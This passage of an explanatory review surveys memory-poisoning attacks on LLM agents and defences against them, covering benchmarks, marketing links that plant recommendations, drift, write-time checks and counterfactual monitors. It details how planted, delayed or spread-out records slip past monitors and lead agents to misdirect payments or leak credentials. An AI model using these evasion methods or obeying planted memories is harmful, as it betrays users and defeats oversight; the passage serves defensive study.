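The brochure took effect through the standing policy. It contained no command to remember anything, so a filter that searches for such commands would have missed it.

The study attributes these channels' exposure to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or track where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, where policies on what to save are vague and compaction instructions don't distinguish trusted from untrusted text. The other five are in the surrounding software. The most basic is that the software usually saves whatever the model decides to save, without checking it first.

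To measure the risk, the researchers built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases covering email, calendars, files and four other kinds of work. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. Each case has two sessions. After the first, a judge (another language model) checks whether the memory store contains the hostile instruction or a paraphrase of it. In the second, the user makes a related request, and the judge checks whether the agent's response follows the stored instruction.

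Dash and colleagues call the storage rate the "attack success rate", although nothing harmful has happened at that point. The "later followed" columns below cover only cases where storage succeeded.

| What the hostile text does | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later followed | HERMES: stored | HERMES: later followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
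| Makes the save depend on an ordinary reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeats a claim so that compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| States a false fact or preference | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Describes a past success that never happened | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Adds a harmful step to a task that becomes a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
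| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives a complete success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the gap must come from the software and prompts around it.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how readily each agent writes and retrieves memories. HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned record is present whether or not it is relevant. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool, and a monitor can log that call.

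I'd put less weight on the stronger claim that agents become "proportionally" easier to poison as they use memory more freely, because testing two agents can't establish a proportion. It's still plausible that freer memory use makes agents easier to poison, which creates a trade-off because eager saving and automatic retrieval also help agents with long tasks.

OpenClaw stored fabricated past successes more often than direct commands to remember something, but it was much more likely to follow the commands once it had stored them. The results therefore don't support a simple ranking of attacks by how blatant they are either.

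Existing prompt-injection detectors gave only partial protection. PromptArmor, the best of the four in the study, uses a 70-billion-parameter model to inspect incoming text. It caught 67.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.0% of harmless inputs. It caught 84.4% of attacks with explicit commands or other recognisable patterns, but 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or work records. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its detection rate from 38.3% to 47.7% and its false-positive rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

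These figures come from a simplified set-up. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the researchers put the hostile text directly into the prompt and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. A real agent would have to find the text itself, which might lower the attacks' success rate, but it often wouldn't get such a clear warning, which might raise it. Other models could also behave quite differently.

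### Recommendations planted through links

The best evidence of memory manipulation in real use comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, about a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Each button was a link that opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combined a request to summarize the page with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future answers.

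Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools whose sellers promote them as a way to get cited more often by AI assistants.

The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the request or whether the prompts changed any recommendations. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract on poisoned advice is hypothetical. Microsoft demonstrated the method with a fictional website, which then appeared among an assistant's saved memories. But it says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier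 in its own Copilot no longer worked. The count also doesn't measure how common the practice is, because it covers only links that appeared in email and Microsoft gives no total for comparison.

Unlike in the brochure example, the hostile text here arrives as the user's own message, which the model should trust more than a tool result. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can send messages as the user, so their rates don't apply to this route.

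However, the route is unusually easy to investigate because the web address contains the whole instruction. A company's mail system may have a readable copy of the address before anyone clicks the link, though a network sensor that can't decrypt traffic would record only a visit to a popular AI service. Microsoft provides search queries for its Defender products that select links to known AI assistants, decode the prompt in the address, and look for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite".

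| Record | What a match establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Links in email or Teams messages | An employee received such a link | Whether anyone opened it |
| Link clicks, if the company uses Microsoft's Safe Links | An employee opened it | Whether the assistant saved the request |
| The assistant's list of saved memories | The assistant saved it | Whether it affected an answer |

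Microsoft says security teams can apply the same search to web proxy logs and browser histories. The search will probably raise some false alarms, because a harmless link might contain a question about computer memory or future interest rates. It also misses instructions inside a document or web page, because those never appear in the link.

### How memory drifts without an attacker

Agents can corrupt their own memories through routine maintenance. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, divide memory drift into three kinds. (They use the term for the stored memory itself, whereas *DriftGuard* (2026) uses it for a change in behaviour that a retrieved memory causes.)

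*Semantic drift* comes mostly from repeated summarising. Each summary drops some detail, and the next one starts from what is left. In the paper's example, a user says they like mildly spicy food. The agent shortens this in its memory to "likes spicy food" and later strengthens it to "loves very spicy food". No single rewrite looks outrageous, but the agent ends up recommending wings made with ghost peppers.

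*Procedural drift* occurs when an agent saves a poor method and keeps reusing it. For example, it might find a complicated workaround for a simple request to another program, save that as the standard method and never try the direct request again. An attacker can exploit this. According to Dash and colleagues, agents that refine their own skills treat every run that finishes without an error as confirmation. A harmful step can therefore become more entrenched each time the agent performs it successfully.

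*Goal drift* is a shift away from the agent's original instructions as biases build up in its memory. For example, Dana might tell her assistant to keep her mornings free for writing. If the assistant then saves many notes about colleagues who want urgent morning meetings, it could start to treat her rule as flexible, even though she never changed it.

Lam and colleagues put outdated facts, such as a note about Priya's old working hours, in a separate category because they were correct when the agent saved them.

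Some experimental evidence suggests that risk grows as an agent accumulates memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested eight memory designs in three office-assistant scenarios, using a protocol that separates the effect of a longer history from changes in the tasks. It reports that violations caused by memory became more likely as the history grew. The same was true of agents similar to OpenClaw, although their failures had a different mechanism. A safety test on a newly installed assistant may therefore underestimate the risk from the same assistant six months later.

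### Measuring the distance from a trusted record

Lam and colleagues propose a measure of semantic drift as part of their Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework. It relies on an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings should have similar lists. The formula is

$$\delta(M_T, K_{\text{true}}) = 1 - \text{sim}(E(M_T), E(K_{\text{true}}))$$

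Here $M_T$ is the memory after $T$ updates, $K_{\text{true}}$ is the trusted reference, and $E$ is the model that computes the embeddings. $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A drift of 0 therefore means the embeddings of the memory and the reference point in the same direction, and larger values mean the memory departs further from the reference.

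Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. Say the original note is "Priya prefers afternoons but can do mornings near a deadline", with the embedding (0.8, 0.6). After one summary, the note's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). Both lists have length 1, so their cosine similarity is the sum of the products:

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.96$$

The drift is 1 − 0.96, or 0.04. If further summaries move the embedding to (0, 1), the similarity falls to 0.6 and the drift rises to 0.4. A monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would accept the first summary and flag the later version.

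Changing "can" to "can't" in the original note reverses its meaning for any meeting near a deadline, but keeps the same subject and almost the same words. An embedding model may therefore place the new note very close to the original, perhaps at (0.75, 0.66). That gives a drift of about 0.003, less than a tenth of the value for the harmless summary. Any threshold low enough to catch this reversal would also flag nearly every harmless rewrite. The problem is worse if the monitor computes one embedding for the whole memory, because one altered note among hundreds will barely change that embedding. For notes about payments or permissions, a defender would need a check that compares the actual claims.

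The measure also depends on the reference used. Nobody has a perfect record of the truth, so Lam and colleagues suggest approximating it with a log of raw observations that the agent can't edit. Comparing memory with this log would show that "mildly" had disappeared from the food preference. But in Dana's case the log would contain the brochure, which the poisoned note would match almost perfectly. The measure detects departures from what the agent observed, which may itself be false. It can also penalise a correct update if the reference still has Priya's old hours.

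Lam and colleagues argue that regularly correcting the memory against the log would limit drift. If each summary adds an error of at most 0.002, then 200 summaries could add a total error of 0.4. Correcting the memory after every 20 summaries would limit the total to 0.04, plus any error that the correction leaves behind. This limit follows almost directly from assuming that the correction works, and making it work is the hard part. They describe the embedding distance as a "tractable proxy". They present SSGM as a conceptual framework and propose experiments to test it, but don't run them.

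### Attacks that look normal at each step

An attacker can imitate gradual drift or plant a record that has no effect until later. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied both in 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each of which follows an agent with memory through several steps. The attacks were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The colleague described the work in an article for The Conversation.

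Slow-drift and backdoor-trigger attacks could escape evaluations that judged each step separately, until their effects appeared in later interactions. Slow drift probably escapes because each change is small enough to pass as an ordinary edit. A monitor that compares each version of a note only with the previous one might accept ten minor changes in a row. Comparing the latest version with the first would show how much the note had changed.

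That comparison wouldn't help with a delayed trigger, because the stored record may not change. The article's example is a line in an employee's notebook saying that a certain person's requests are already approved. The line has no effect until that person makes a request. An evaluator who tests the agent just after the line appears will see normal behaviour and may wrongly conclude that the attack failed.

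The researchers also found that in some trajectories, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack took effect. A security team that closes an alert as soon as the agent behaves normally again could therefore stop watching too early.

The article recommends judging the whole sequence of interactions, which makes sense given these results. But it doesn't give detection rates for the four attack types or say how often such a monitor would flag harmless sequences. The false alarm rate matters because a useful memory also changes over time. Dana's assistant should behave differently after months of learning her preferences, and a monitor would have to distinguish that from an attack.

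## Can harmful memories be caught when they are written or stored?

Checks made when a memory is saved can stop many poisoned memories, especially those that contain an explicit instruction. They are less effective against plausible statements, such as the invoice address in the supplier's brochure. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a paper on the drawbacks of memory defences in ordinary use, sorts defences by whether they act when an agent writes a memory, reads it or acts on it. A write-time check can keep a bad record out of every later session, but it has to judge the record without knowing what the user will ask for later.

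### Six controls

Each control addresses a different failure. The last column applies it to the note that Dana's assistant saved from the brochure.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Likely result for the brochure note |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifier, which looks for injected instructions | The agent saves openly hostile text | Passes, because the note reads like an ordinary fact |
| Intent check, which compares the write with the user's request | A document causes a save that the user never wanted | Flagged, because Dana asked only for a summary |
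| Record of origin | An outsider's claim later looks like the user's own statement | Saved, but labelled as the supplier's claim |
| Trust score, which combines several signals into one number | The agent treats weak and strong evidence alike | Depends on who or what does the scoring |
| Integrity hash | Someone edits a stored record without going through the agent | Passes, because the assistant saved the note itself |
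| Snapshot | Nobody can undo the damage | Removed, along with every useful note saved since |

Only the intent check is likely to flag the note, but a strict version would also reject "Priya prefers afternoon meetings", because Dana never asked the assistant to save that either. Loosening the check to accept anything useful to Dana might let both notes through.

If the assistant labels each note with its source, it can avoid that choice by keeping both notes and treating them differently later. It also has to preserve these labels when it maintains its memory. If it merges a supplier's claim and Dana's instruction into one summary, the summary should carry the label of the less trusted source.

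Dash and colleagues recommend narrow write policies as the simplest first defence. The monitor would compare each proposed memory with what the agent may store, which actions it may take and which addresses it may contact. For Dana, a rule could allow payment details only from her or the finance department. That rule would stop the brochure note without anyone having to recognise it as an attack.

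A monitor also has to check what was actually saved. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned memories from storage to repair, compares the contents of the memory store before and after the session. It relies on neither the agent's own account of what it saved nor a successful call to a memory tool as proof of storage. Defenders can use the same comparison, which is useful because a memory system may rewrite, merge or drop a note after it accepts the call.

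Recovery also depends on these records. Restoring a three-week-old snapshot would delete three weeks of Dana's legitimate notes. A recovery tool in *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, instead deletes memories from untrusted sources and quarantines suspicious ones from trusted sources. The operator can preview each action and, by default, restore what the tool deletes. But the tool can select memories by source only if the agent saved the source, which Dana's assistant didn't do.

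### Microsoft's design for Copilot

In June 2026, Microsoft described how it protects the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. The company gave no error rates, so readers can't tell how many harmful memories its checks miss or how many useful ones they reject.

The design has three main parts:

1. **Screening on write.** Microsoft's prompt-injection classifiers inspect content and strip out malicious instructions before anything enters memory.
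2. **Task Adherence.** Copilot is designed to check every explicit memory write for a mismatch between the tool call and what the user wanted.
3. **Audit events.** Copilot records each memory update in the organisation's audit logs. Analysts can search for a field called `MemoryUpdated` in Microsoft's Defender and Sentinel security products and combine it with their other data.

Microsoft uses a hypothetical attack to show why the second part is needed. A user opens a shared document with hidden instructions, and nothing happens. Days later, an ordinary message from the user triggers those instructions, and the assistant updates its memory so that the attacker receives changes to the user's schedule. By then the document is no longer the newest text in the conversation, and the update appears to follow from the user's message. A check on the update could still detect that the message had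 nothing to do with sharing a schedule. Dash and colleagues found that attacks which wait for a user's reply were among the most likely to get a record stored, so this kind of attack is realistic.

Many agents also save memories through background summaries. Microsoft's description uses the word "explicit" and doesn't make clear whether Task Adherence covers those memories too. The company notes that memory changes usually happen separately from the user's conversation, which makes it hard for a person to approve each one.

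The audit event helps investigators narrow the period they need to examine. If Dana used Copilot, an analyst could look for memory updates shortly after she opened files from outside the company, though most matches would probably be harmless. An update event alone wouldn't link the source document to the saved memory and its later influence. Microsoft describes that full traceability as a goal.

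Two of Microsoft's design principles apply beyond its own products. One is to establish what the user intended and where the information came from before saving it. The other is to enforce access and isolation with ordinary code, not with instructions to the model. Microsoft also keeps Copilot's memories under the same retention and search rules as mail, so an administrator can find and delete them with existing tools.

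### Rules that anyone can inspect

Agent Memory Guard is an open-source program from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. It sits between an agent and its memory store and screens every read and write:

1. Detectors search the text for signs of prompt injection, for passwords and personal data, and for abnormal size. Others look for changes to protected fields and for unusually rapid rewriting.
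2. For fields that should never change, such as a user's identifier, the program compares a hash of the current value with a saved one.
3. A policy file maps each finding to an action. The program can allow the text, redact part of it, quarantine it or block it.
4. The program logs each decision. It can also take snapshots, which let an operator restore an earlier state of the memory.

Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports a test in which the program caught 37 of 40 attacks (92.5%) and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples. The median delay was 59 microseconds, too short for a user to notice.

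The published percentages and the three misses imply these counts:

| Type of attack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection and changes to protected fields | 23 of 23 |
| Leaks of sensitive data | 10 of 12 |
| Abnormal size | 4 of 5 |

The categories matter more than the total because at least 17 of the 40 cases involve leaked credentials or oversized records, which have little to do with false beliefs. The brochure note is short and contains no secret or obvious command, so these detectors would probably let it through. The project also compiled its own attack set by hand, and a program tends to do well on attacks its developers had in mind. Vaishnavi Gudur, who created the project, calls the current detectors "a first layer".

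The protected fields are probably the most useful part for Dana. If her company stored the finance department's address in a field that only an administrator can change, the assistant couldn't overwrite it, however convincing the brochure was. A free-text note could still contradict the field, so the mail tool would have to read the address from the field.

#### What no false alarms in 15 samples means

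Zero false alarms is less reassuring than it sounds, because 15 samples are very few. Suppose the true false-positive rate is $p$ and the samples are independent. The chance of getting through all 15 without a false alarm is then

$$(1-p)^{15}$$

A program that wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories would still have a $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%, chance of a perfect score on 15 harmless memories.

The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

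$$(1-p)^{15} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

The test result is therefore consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 18%. At that rate, if Dana's assistant tried to save 50 harmless notes in a week, about nine would trigger false alarms. The actual rate may well be close to zero, but lowering the limit to 1% would require 299 harmless samples with no false alarms, and those samples would have to resemble the notes that real agents save.

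### When the scorer believes the attacker

Trust scores are meant to replace fixed rules with a broader judgement. Sunil and colleagues tested them in January 2026 while replicating MINJA, the attack that poisons memory through ordinary queries. Their agent answers questions about health records, and the attacker tries to make it return one patient's data when a clinician asks about another.

Without a defence, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B when the memory was empty. With six legitimate records already stored, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to about 7% and 0%. Retrieving ten records at a time instead of three raised them to 38% and 27%. These results come from one pair of patients and 50 variants of the hostile text, so the exact rates may not carry over to other agents.

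The researchers then gave every proposed memory a score from 0 to 1. A guard, running on the same model as the agent, rated the answer's relevance and the safety of its code. The system adjusted the rating after comparing the answer with the correct one, looking for known patterns and, optionally, running the code again in a sandbox. It saved only records with a high score. Trust in each record then declined with age, and the agent was meant to ignore records that fell below a threshold.

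Two runs with 101 hostile queries went wrong in opposite ways:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed memories | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Saved | 0 | 82 |
| Poisoned records among those saved | 0 | 54 |
| Scores of saved records | None saved | All 1.0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the defence kept out poisoned records by saving nothing, so the agent effectively had no long-term memory. With Gemini, about two-thirds of the saved records were poisoned.

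Sunil and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs careful calibration, but no threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned records from the 28 harmless ones in the Gemini run, because all of them had the maximum score. Reducing trust with age wouldn't have separated them either, because harmless and poisoned records of the same age lose trust equally fast. The scores seem to have measured the model's confidence, and the same model had already accepted the attacker's explanation.

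The researchers suggest checking a claim against a database that the agent can't edit. That would help with patient identifiers, because a hospital has an authoritative list of them. It would also work for the finance department's address. But there is no such list for most of what a personal assistant remembers. The comparison with correct answers has the same limit, since those answers came from the test dataset.

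### Warning the model, or cleaning the document

*Hidden in Memory*, from May 2026, tested the simpler approach of telling the assistant not to save anything that an outside document asks it to save. The researchers created 700 pairs, each matching a realistic document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false memory about the user. In 500 pairs, the false memory was meant to change the assistant's opinions or conversation, and in the other 200, its actions.

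The table covers the 500 conversational cases, with assistants that write their own memories through a tool. Each figure is the percentage of cases where the assistant saved the false memory.

| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Marked documents | Plain warning and marked documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 69.6 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
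| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 | 0.4 | 78.8 | 68.2 |

The plain warning is a direct instruction in the system prompt. A program produced the optimised warning by repeatedly rewriting it and keeping what worked. "Marked documents" means the software put labels around outside text and added a strict reminder not to form memories from it.

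The same plain warning removed the problem for Gemini but did almost nothing for GPT-5.5. Marking the documents worked well for GPT-5.5 but poorly for DeepSeek. A company should therefore repeat the test when it changes models, because a warning that protects one model may not protect another. Attacks adapted to a defence succeeded more often against some models, so these figures may overstate how well the defences work.

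The software around the model also affects how vulnerable it is. GPT-5.5 was much less vulnerable when the researchers ran it with a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which presents documents and memory tools differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed fairly resistant to the action-related attacks even in more permissive set-ups, which may reflect its safety training. Without a defence, it saved 6.5% of the false memories from these attacks, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5.

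The researchers also tested 25 attacks by hand in the ordinary web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked, so these aren't general success rates, but they show that the problem also occurs outside a laboratory set-up.

The plain and optimised warnings didn't stop the assistants from saving things when users directly asked them to. But normal use also includes saving memories from outside text. The note about Priya's afternoons came from her mail, so a strict ban on such memories would have blocked it too.

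In some assistants, a separate *memory manager* reads the conversation afterwards and decides what to keep. Without a defence, this arrangement saved fewer false memories with every model than when the assistant wrote its own. In the conversational cases, the share saved ranged from 13.6% for Claude to 86.4% for DeepSeek. But this arrangement is harder to protect with a warning to the assistant, because the manager may run later and has its own instructions.

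Cleaning each outside document before the assistant reads it could protect both arrangements. The researchers tested a scanner that uses a language model to find and remove any passage meant to plant a memory. The best version used Gemma-4-26B, an open model small enough for many companies to run themselves, and scored above 0.96 on localisation, which measures how well the scanner locates the hostile passage. This score isn't a recall or false-positive rate, so it can't be compared directly with Agent Memory Guard's 92.5%.

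Another detector used the model's internal activations as the model processed a document. After training on as few as 125 documents, it had an AUROC above 0.95, meaning it ranked a random poisoned document above a random clean one more than 95% of the time. Like MindGuard, it needs access that customers of a commercial model don't have.

### Stricter saving and what it costs

A defender can also judge each proposed memory by asking a language model specific questions and combining the answers with ordinary code. *When Agents Remember Too Much*, published in July 2026, describes a version called AM-Sentry, which has three levels of strictness.

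The first level asks a model only whether the memory might be useful. The second asks for four scores between 0 and 1: how identifiable and close the source is ($o$), how reliable the information is ($r$), how much the memory resembles an instruction ($t$), and how useful it will be ($u$). The code then calculates usefulness and vulnerability:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad V = t(1-o)$$

It saves the memory if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

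Suppose the judge treats the brochure like an untrusted email ($o = 0.2$, $r = 0$) and considers the invoice address essential ($u = 1$). Usefulness is then 0.6, which is high enough. If the judge classes the note as a workflow ($t = 0.7$), vulnerability is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, and the assistant saves it. If the judge calls it an instruction ($t = 1$), vulnerability is 0.8 and the assistant rejects it. The formula is transparent, but the result depends on a label that a language model chooses. The scale also rates contact details as almost harmless, although a false address would misdirect Dana's invoice.

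The third level scores each memory on seven criteria, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. A high risk of changing the agent's behaviour leads to immediate rejection. A second model then reviews the scores for signs that hostile text influenced the model that assigned them.

The researchers ran 16 GhostWriter attacks, delivered by email or calendar invitation, against five memory designs and four models. Without a defence, the models saved about 98% of the poisoned records overall. The second level of defence still let through at least 70% with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third reduced the average to 15% with those two models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Llama 3.1 8B saved 77%, apparently because it couldn't handle the more complicated checklist. A small, inexpensive judge may therefore provide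 little protection.

AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them. With that screen and the strictest saving policy, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time, or 20% with Llama. Those figures cover both stages, so they don't measure the write-time check alone.

To measure usefulness, the researchers gave each agent 32 emails and calendar events from an invented working week. They tested whether it could recall facts, keep up with changes such as a moved deadline, and use the right tools. For A-Mem, one of the five designs, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen typically lowered answer overlap, scored from 0 to 1, by 0.01 to 0.04. Accuracy in choosing tools changed little. Usefulness fell more for some other designs, particularly ExpeL, which learns from past tasks.

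These results suggest that a strict policy can be practical, at least with a capable model. But one working week is a short test for persistent memory. If the policy wrongly rejects a preference that Dana mentions once, the loss may not show until months later. The researchers also chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and haven't tested the system against attackers who know how it works.

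### Harm that no single record contains

All these checks judge one proposed memory at a time. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is enough, using 1,227 cases and ten models. In each case, the agent first stores harmless background records. The attacker then adds one or more false records through a user's message, a tool result or another agent. Later, the user makes an ordinary request.

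The benchmark has three levels:

- **Direct.** One record contains the whole false claim, such as a new address for a company's production server.
- **Spread out.** Several harmless-looking records add up to the false claim. For example, one might mention that a second server exists, another that it is faster, and a third its address.
- **Dormant.** One record has no effect until a certain situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly report.

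Gao and colleagues measured the percentage of the agent's final responses that matched what the attacker wanted, so lower figures are better. This measure is stricter than counting stored records.

| Defence | Direct | Spread out | Dormant | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 |
| Consistency check on write | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Language model as judge on write | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
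| Input moderation, from Sunil and colleagues | 14.7 | 31.6 | 39.6 | 30.8 |
| Memory sanitisation, from Sunil and colleagues | 8.4 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 27.3 |
| Several defences combined | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 |

The consistency check compares a proposed memory with existing ones before saving it. It prevented about nine in ten of the direct attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only a little over half of the spread-out ones and about two-thirds of the dormant ones. The two defences from January did better here than their original runs suggested, and more than halved the overall attack success rate. Combining a write-time check with an anomaly filter and a preference for reliable sources at retrieval worked best.

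Gao and colleagues argue that write-time checks have a structural blind spot for both spread-out and dormant attacks. Their case is weaker for dormant attacks, which the language-model judge reduced by about 75%, slightly more than direct ones. This makes sense because a dormant record often names both the situation and the harmful action, so a careful reader can object before the situation arises. In a spread-out attack, no single record contains the harmful claim, so even a perfect reader who sees one record at a time may have no reason to reject it.

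The researchers confirmed this by removing records from the agent's prompt and running the request again. For two records $i$ and $j$, they calculated

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much the response changes without record $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is how much it changes without records $i$ and $j$. Suppose an attack needs both records, so removing either one or both changes the response by 0.5. The interaction is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the records acted independently, it would be zero. The average interaction in the spread-out cases was 0.176, which is consistent with the records working together.

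A monitor would have to read each new record alongside related ones already in the store to catch such an attack on write. Storing each record's source would help, because three notes about the same server from one outside source should be reviewed together. But the comparisons take more work as the store grows, and honest sources also send several messages on one subject, so some of the grouped records will be harmless.

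The defences barely affected normal tasks. Accuracy without any poison was 94.4% with no defence and 93.8% with the combined one. However, those runs stored only the background records, so the figures don't measure how often a check would reject a genuine change. If Dana's finance department really moved to a new address, a consistency check would find the same contradiction as in an attack.

Agents that stored incoming text in intact chunks were the easiest to corrupt, while those that broke it into separate facts were more resistant. Attacks through tool results and other agents worked better than those through the user's own messages. Many attacks that were split into pieces failed even after the agent had saved every piece, because it retrieved only three records for each request and didn't always retrieve all the pieces at once.

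## How can a monitor find the retrieved memory that changed an agent's action?

An airline-booking agent in *DriftGuard* retrieves five memories before it searches for a flight and pays. One is harmless but looks suspicious because its wording is unusual, it closely matches the request, and the model gives it a lot of attention. Another looks like a routine payment note but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent uses that address, leaks the user's credentials and reports a successful booking.

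A filter that judges a memory's wording when the agent saves it could easily reject the first record and keep the second, the payment note. Ranking the memories by attention, as MindGuard does with tool descriptions, would also pick the wrong record. The payment note is responsible because the agent would have acted differently without its harmful content. The most direct way to check this is to rerun the task with the note changed.

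### Changing one memory at a time

In a *counterfactual* test, the monitor restores the agent and its tools to their state just before an action. It then neutralises one memory by rewriting it to remove harmful instructions while keeping its ordinary facts. The monitor lets the agent continue and compares the result with a run that uses the original memory. In the airline case, the leak stops only when the monitor neutralises the payment note.

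In symbols, the two runs are

$$\tau = \text{Rollout}(q, h, M) \qquad \tau^{(k)} = \text{Rollout}\big(q, h, (M \setminus \{m_k\}) \cup \{I(m_k)\}\big)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $h$ is what the agent has done so far, $M$ is the set of retrieved memories, and $I(m_k)$ is the neutralised version of memory $k$. Nothing else differs between the runs at the start, so a later difference is evidence of a memory-caused deviation, which is a change in the agent's action or outcome that a retrieved memory produced.

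Deleting the memory would be simpler than rewriting it, but it would make useful notes look malicious. Without the note "Priya prefers afternoon meetings", Dana's assistant might propose 10 am, and the test would show that the note had changed the assistant's action. A good rewrite would leave that note unchanged.

Testing $K$ memories takes $K$ extra reruns, because the monitor has to change each memory separately. Each rerun continues to the end of the task and calls the tools again. If an agent takes four actions and retrieves five memories before each action, the monitor needs 20 extra reruns for one task. In tests with two to five memories, this direct method was about 20 times slower than DriftGuard.

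### From reruns to a prediction

DriftGuard avoids this delay by doing the reruns in advance, on training tasks, and training a model to predict their results:

1. **Rerun in pairs.** For each memory at each action, DriftGuard runs the agent with the original memory and with the neutralised one. Both runs start from the same saved state and use the same random seed. It repeats the comparison three times.
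2. **Label each pair.** It gives each pair the four yes-or-no labels in the table below.
3. **Take a majority vote.** A label becomes "yes" if at least two of the three pairs agree.
4. **Train a risk model.** A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, learns to predict the four labels. It receives the request, the history, all the retrieved memories and a description of what the task requires, but not the agent's planned action or anything that happens later.
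5. **Score each memory.** In live use, the model estimates four probabilities for each retrieved memory, and DriftGuard keeps the highest.
6. **Neutralise the risky ones.** If the score reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent uses it.

| Label | "Yes" if neutralising the memory |
|---|---|
| Action changed ($y_{\text{act}}$) | Changes the next tool, its arguments, or the order or target of the calls |
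| Attack removed ($y_{\text{att}}$) | Makes a successful attack fail |
| Violation removed ($y_{\text{vio}}$) | Prevents a policy violation that otherwise happened |
| Task recovered ($y_{\text{task}}$) | Lets the agent complete a task that it otherwise failed |

The last three labels count only improvements. If $a$ is 1 when the attack succeeds in the original run, and $a^{(k)}$ is the same for the rerun, then

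$$y_{\text{att}} = \mathbb{1}[a = 1 \text{ and } a^{(k)} = 0]$$

The violation label has the same form. The task label reverses it, because there 1 means success. For each label $c$, the vote over three repetitions and the final risk score are

$$y_c = \mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{r=1}^{3} y_{c,r} > \tfrac{3}{2}\right] \qquad s_k = \max(\hat{y}_{\text{act}}, \hat{y}_{\text{att}}, \hat{y}_{\text{vio}}, \hat{y}_{\text{task}})$$

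where a hat marks the model's estimate. If the estimates for one memory are 0.06, 0.21, 0.03 and 0.09, its score is 0.21, and DriftGuard neutralises it at any threshold up to that value.

A monitor that compares only the agent's next action would miss many attacks. In the training data for each of the three live-defence benchmarks, at least 46% of the memories with an "attack removed" label had no "action changed" label. For those memories, the agent's next action stayed the same and the harm came later.

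### How many of its flags are correct?

The researchers first tested detection on three sets of attacks: MINJA on health records, AgentPoison on planning for self-driving cars, and MPBench. They also gave three general-purpose models the same information and asked them to estimate the four probabilities. Claude Opus 5, with worked examples in its prompt, was the best of these in every case.

The base rate in this table is the share of retrieved memories that caused a deviation, which is also the average precision of random guessing.

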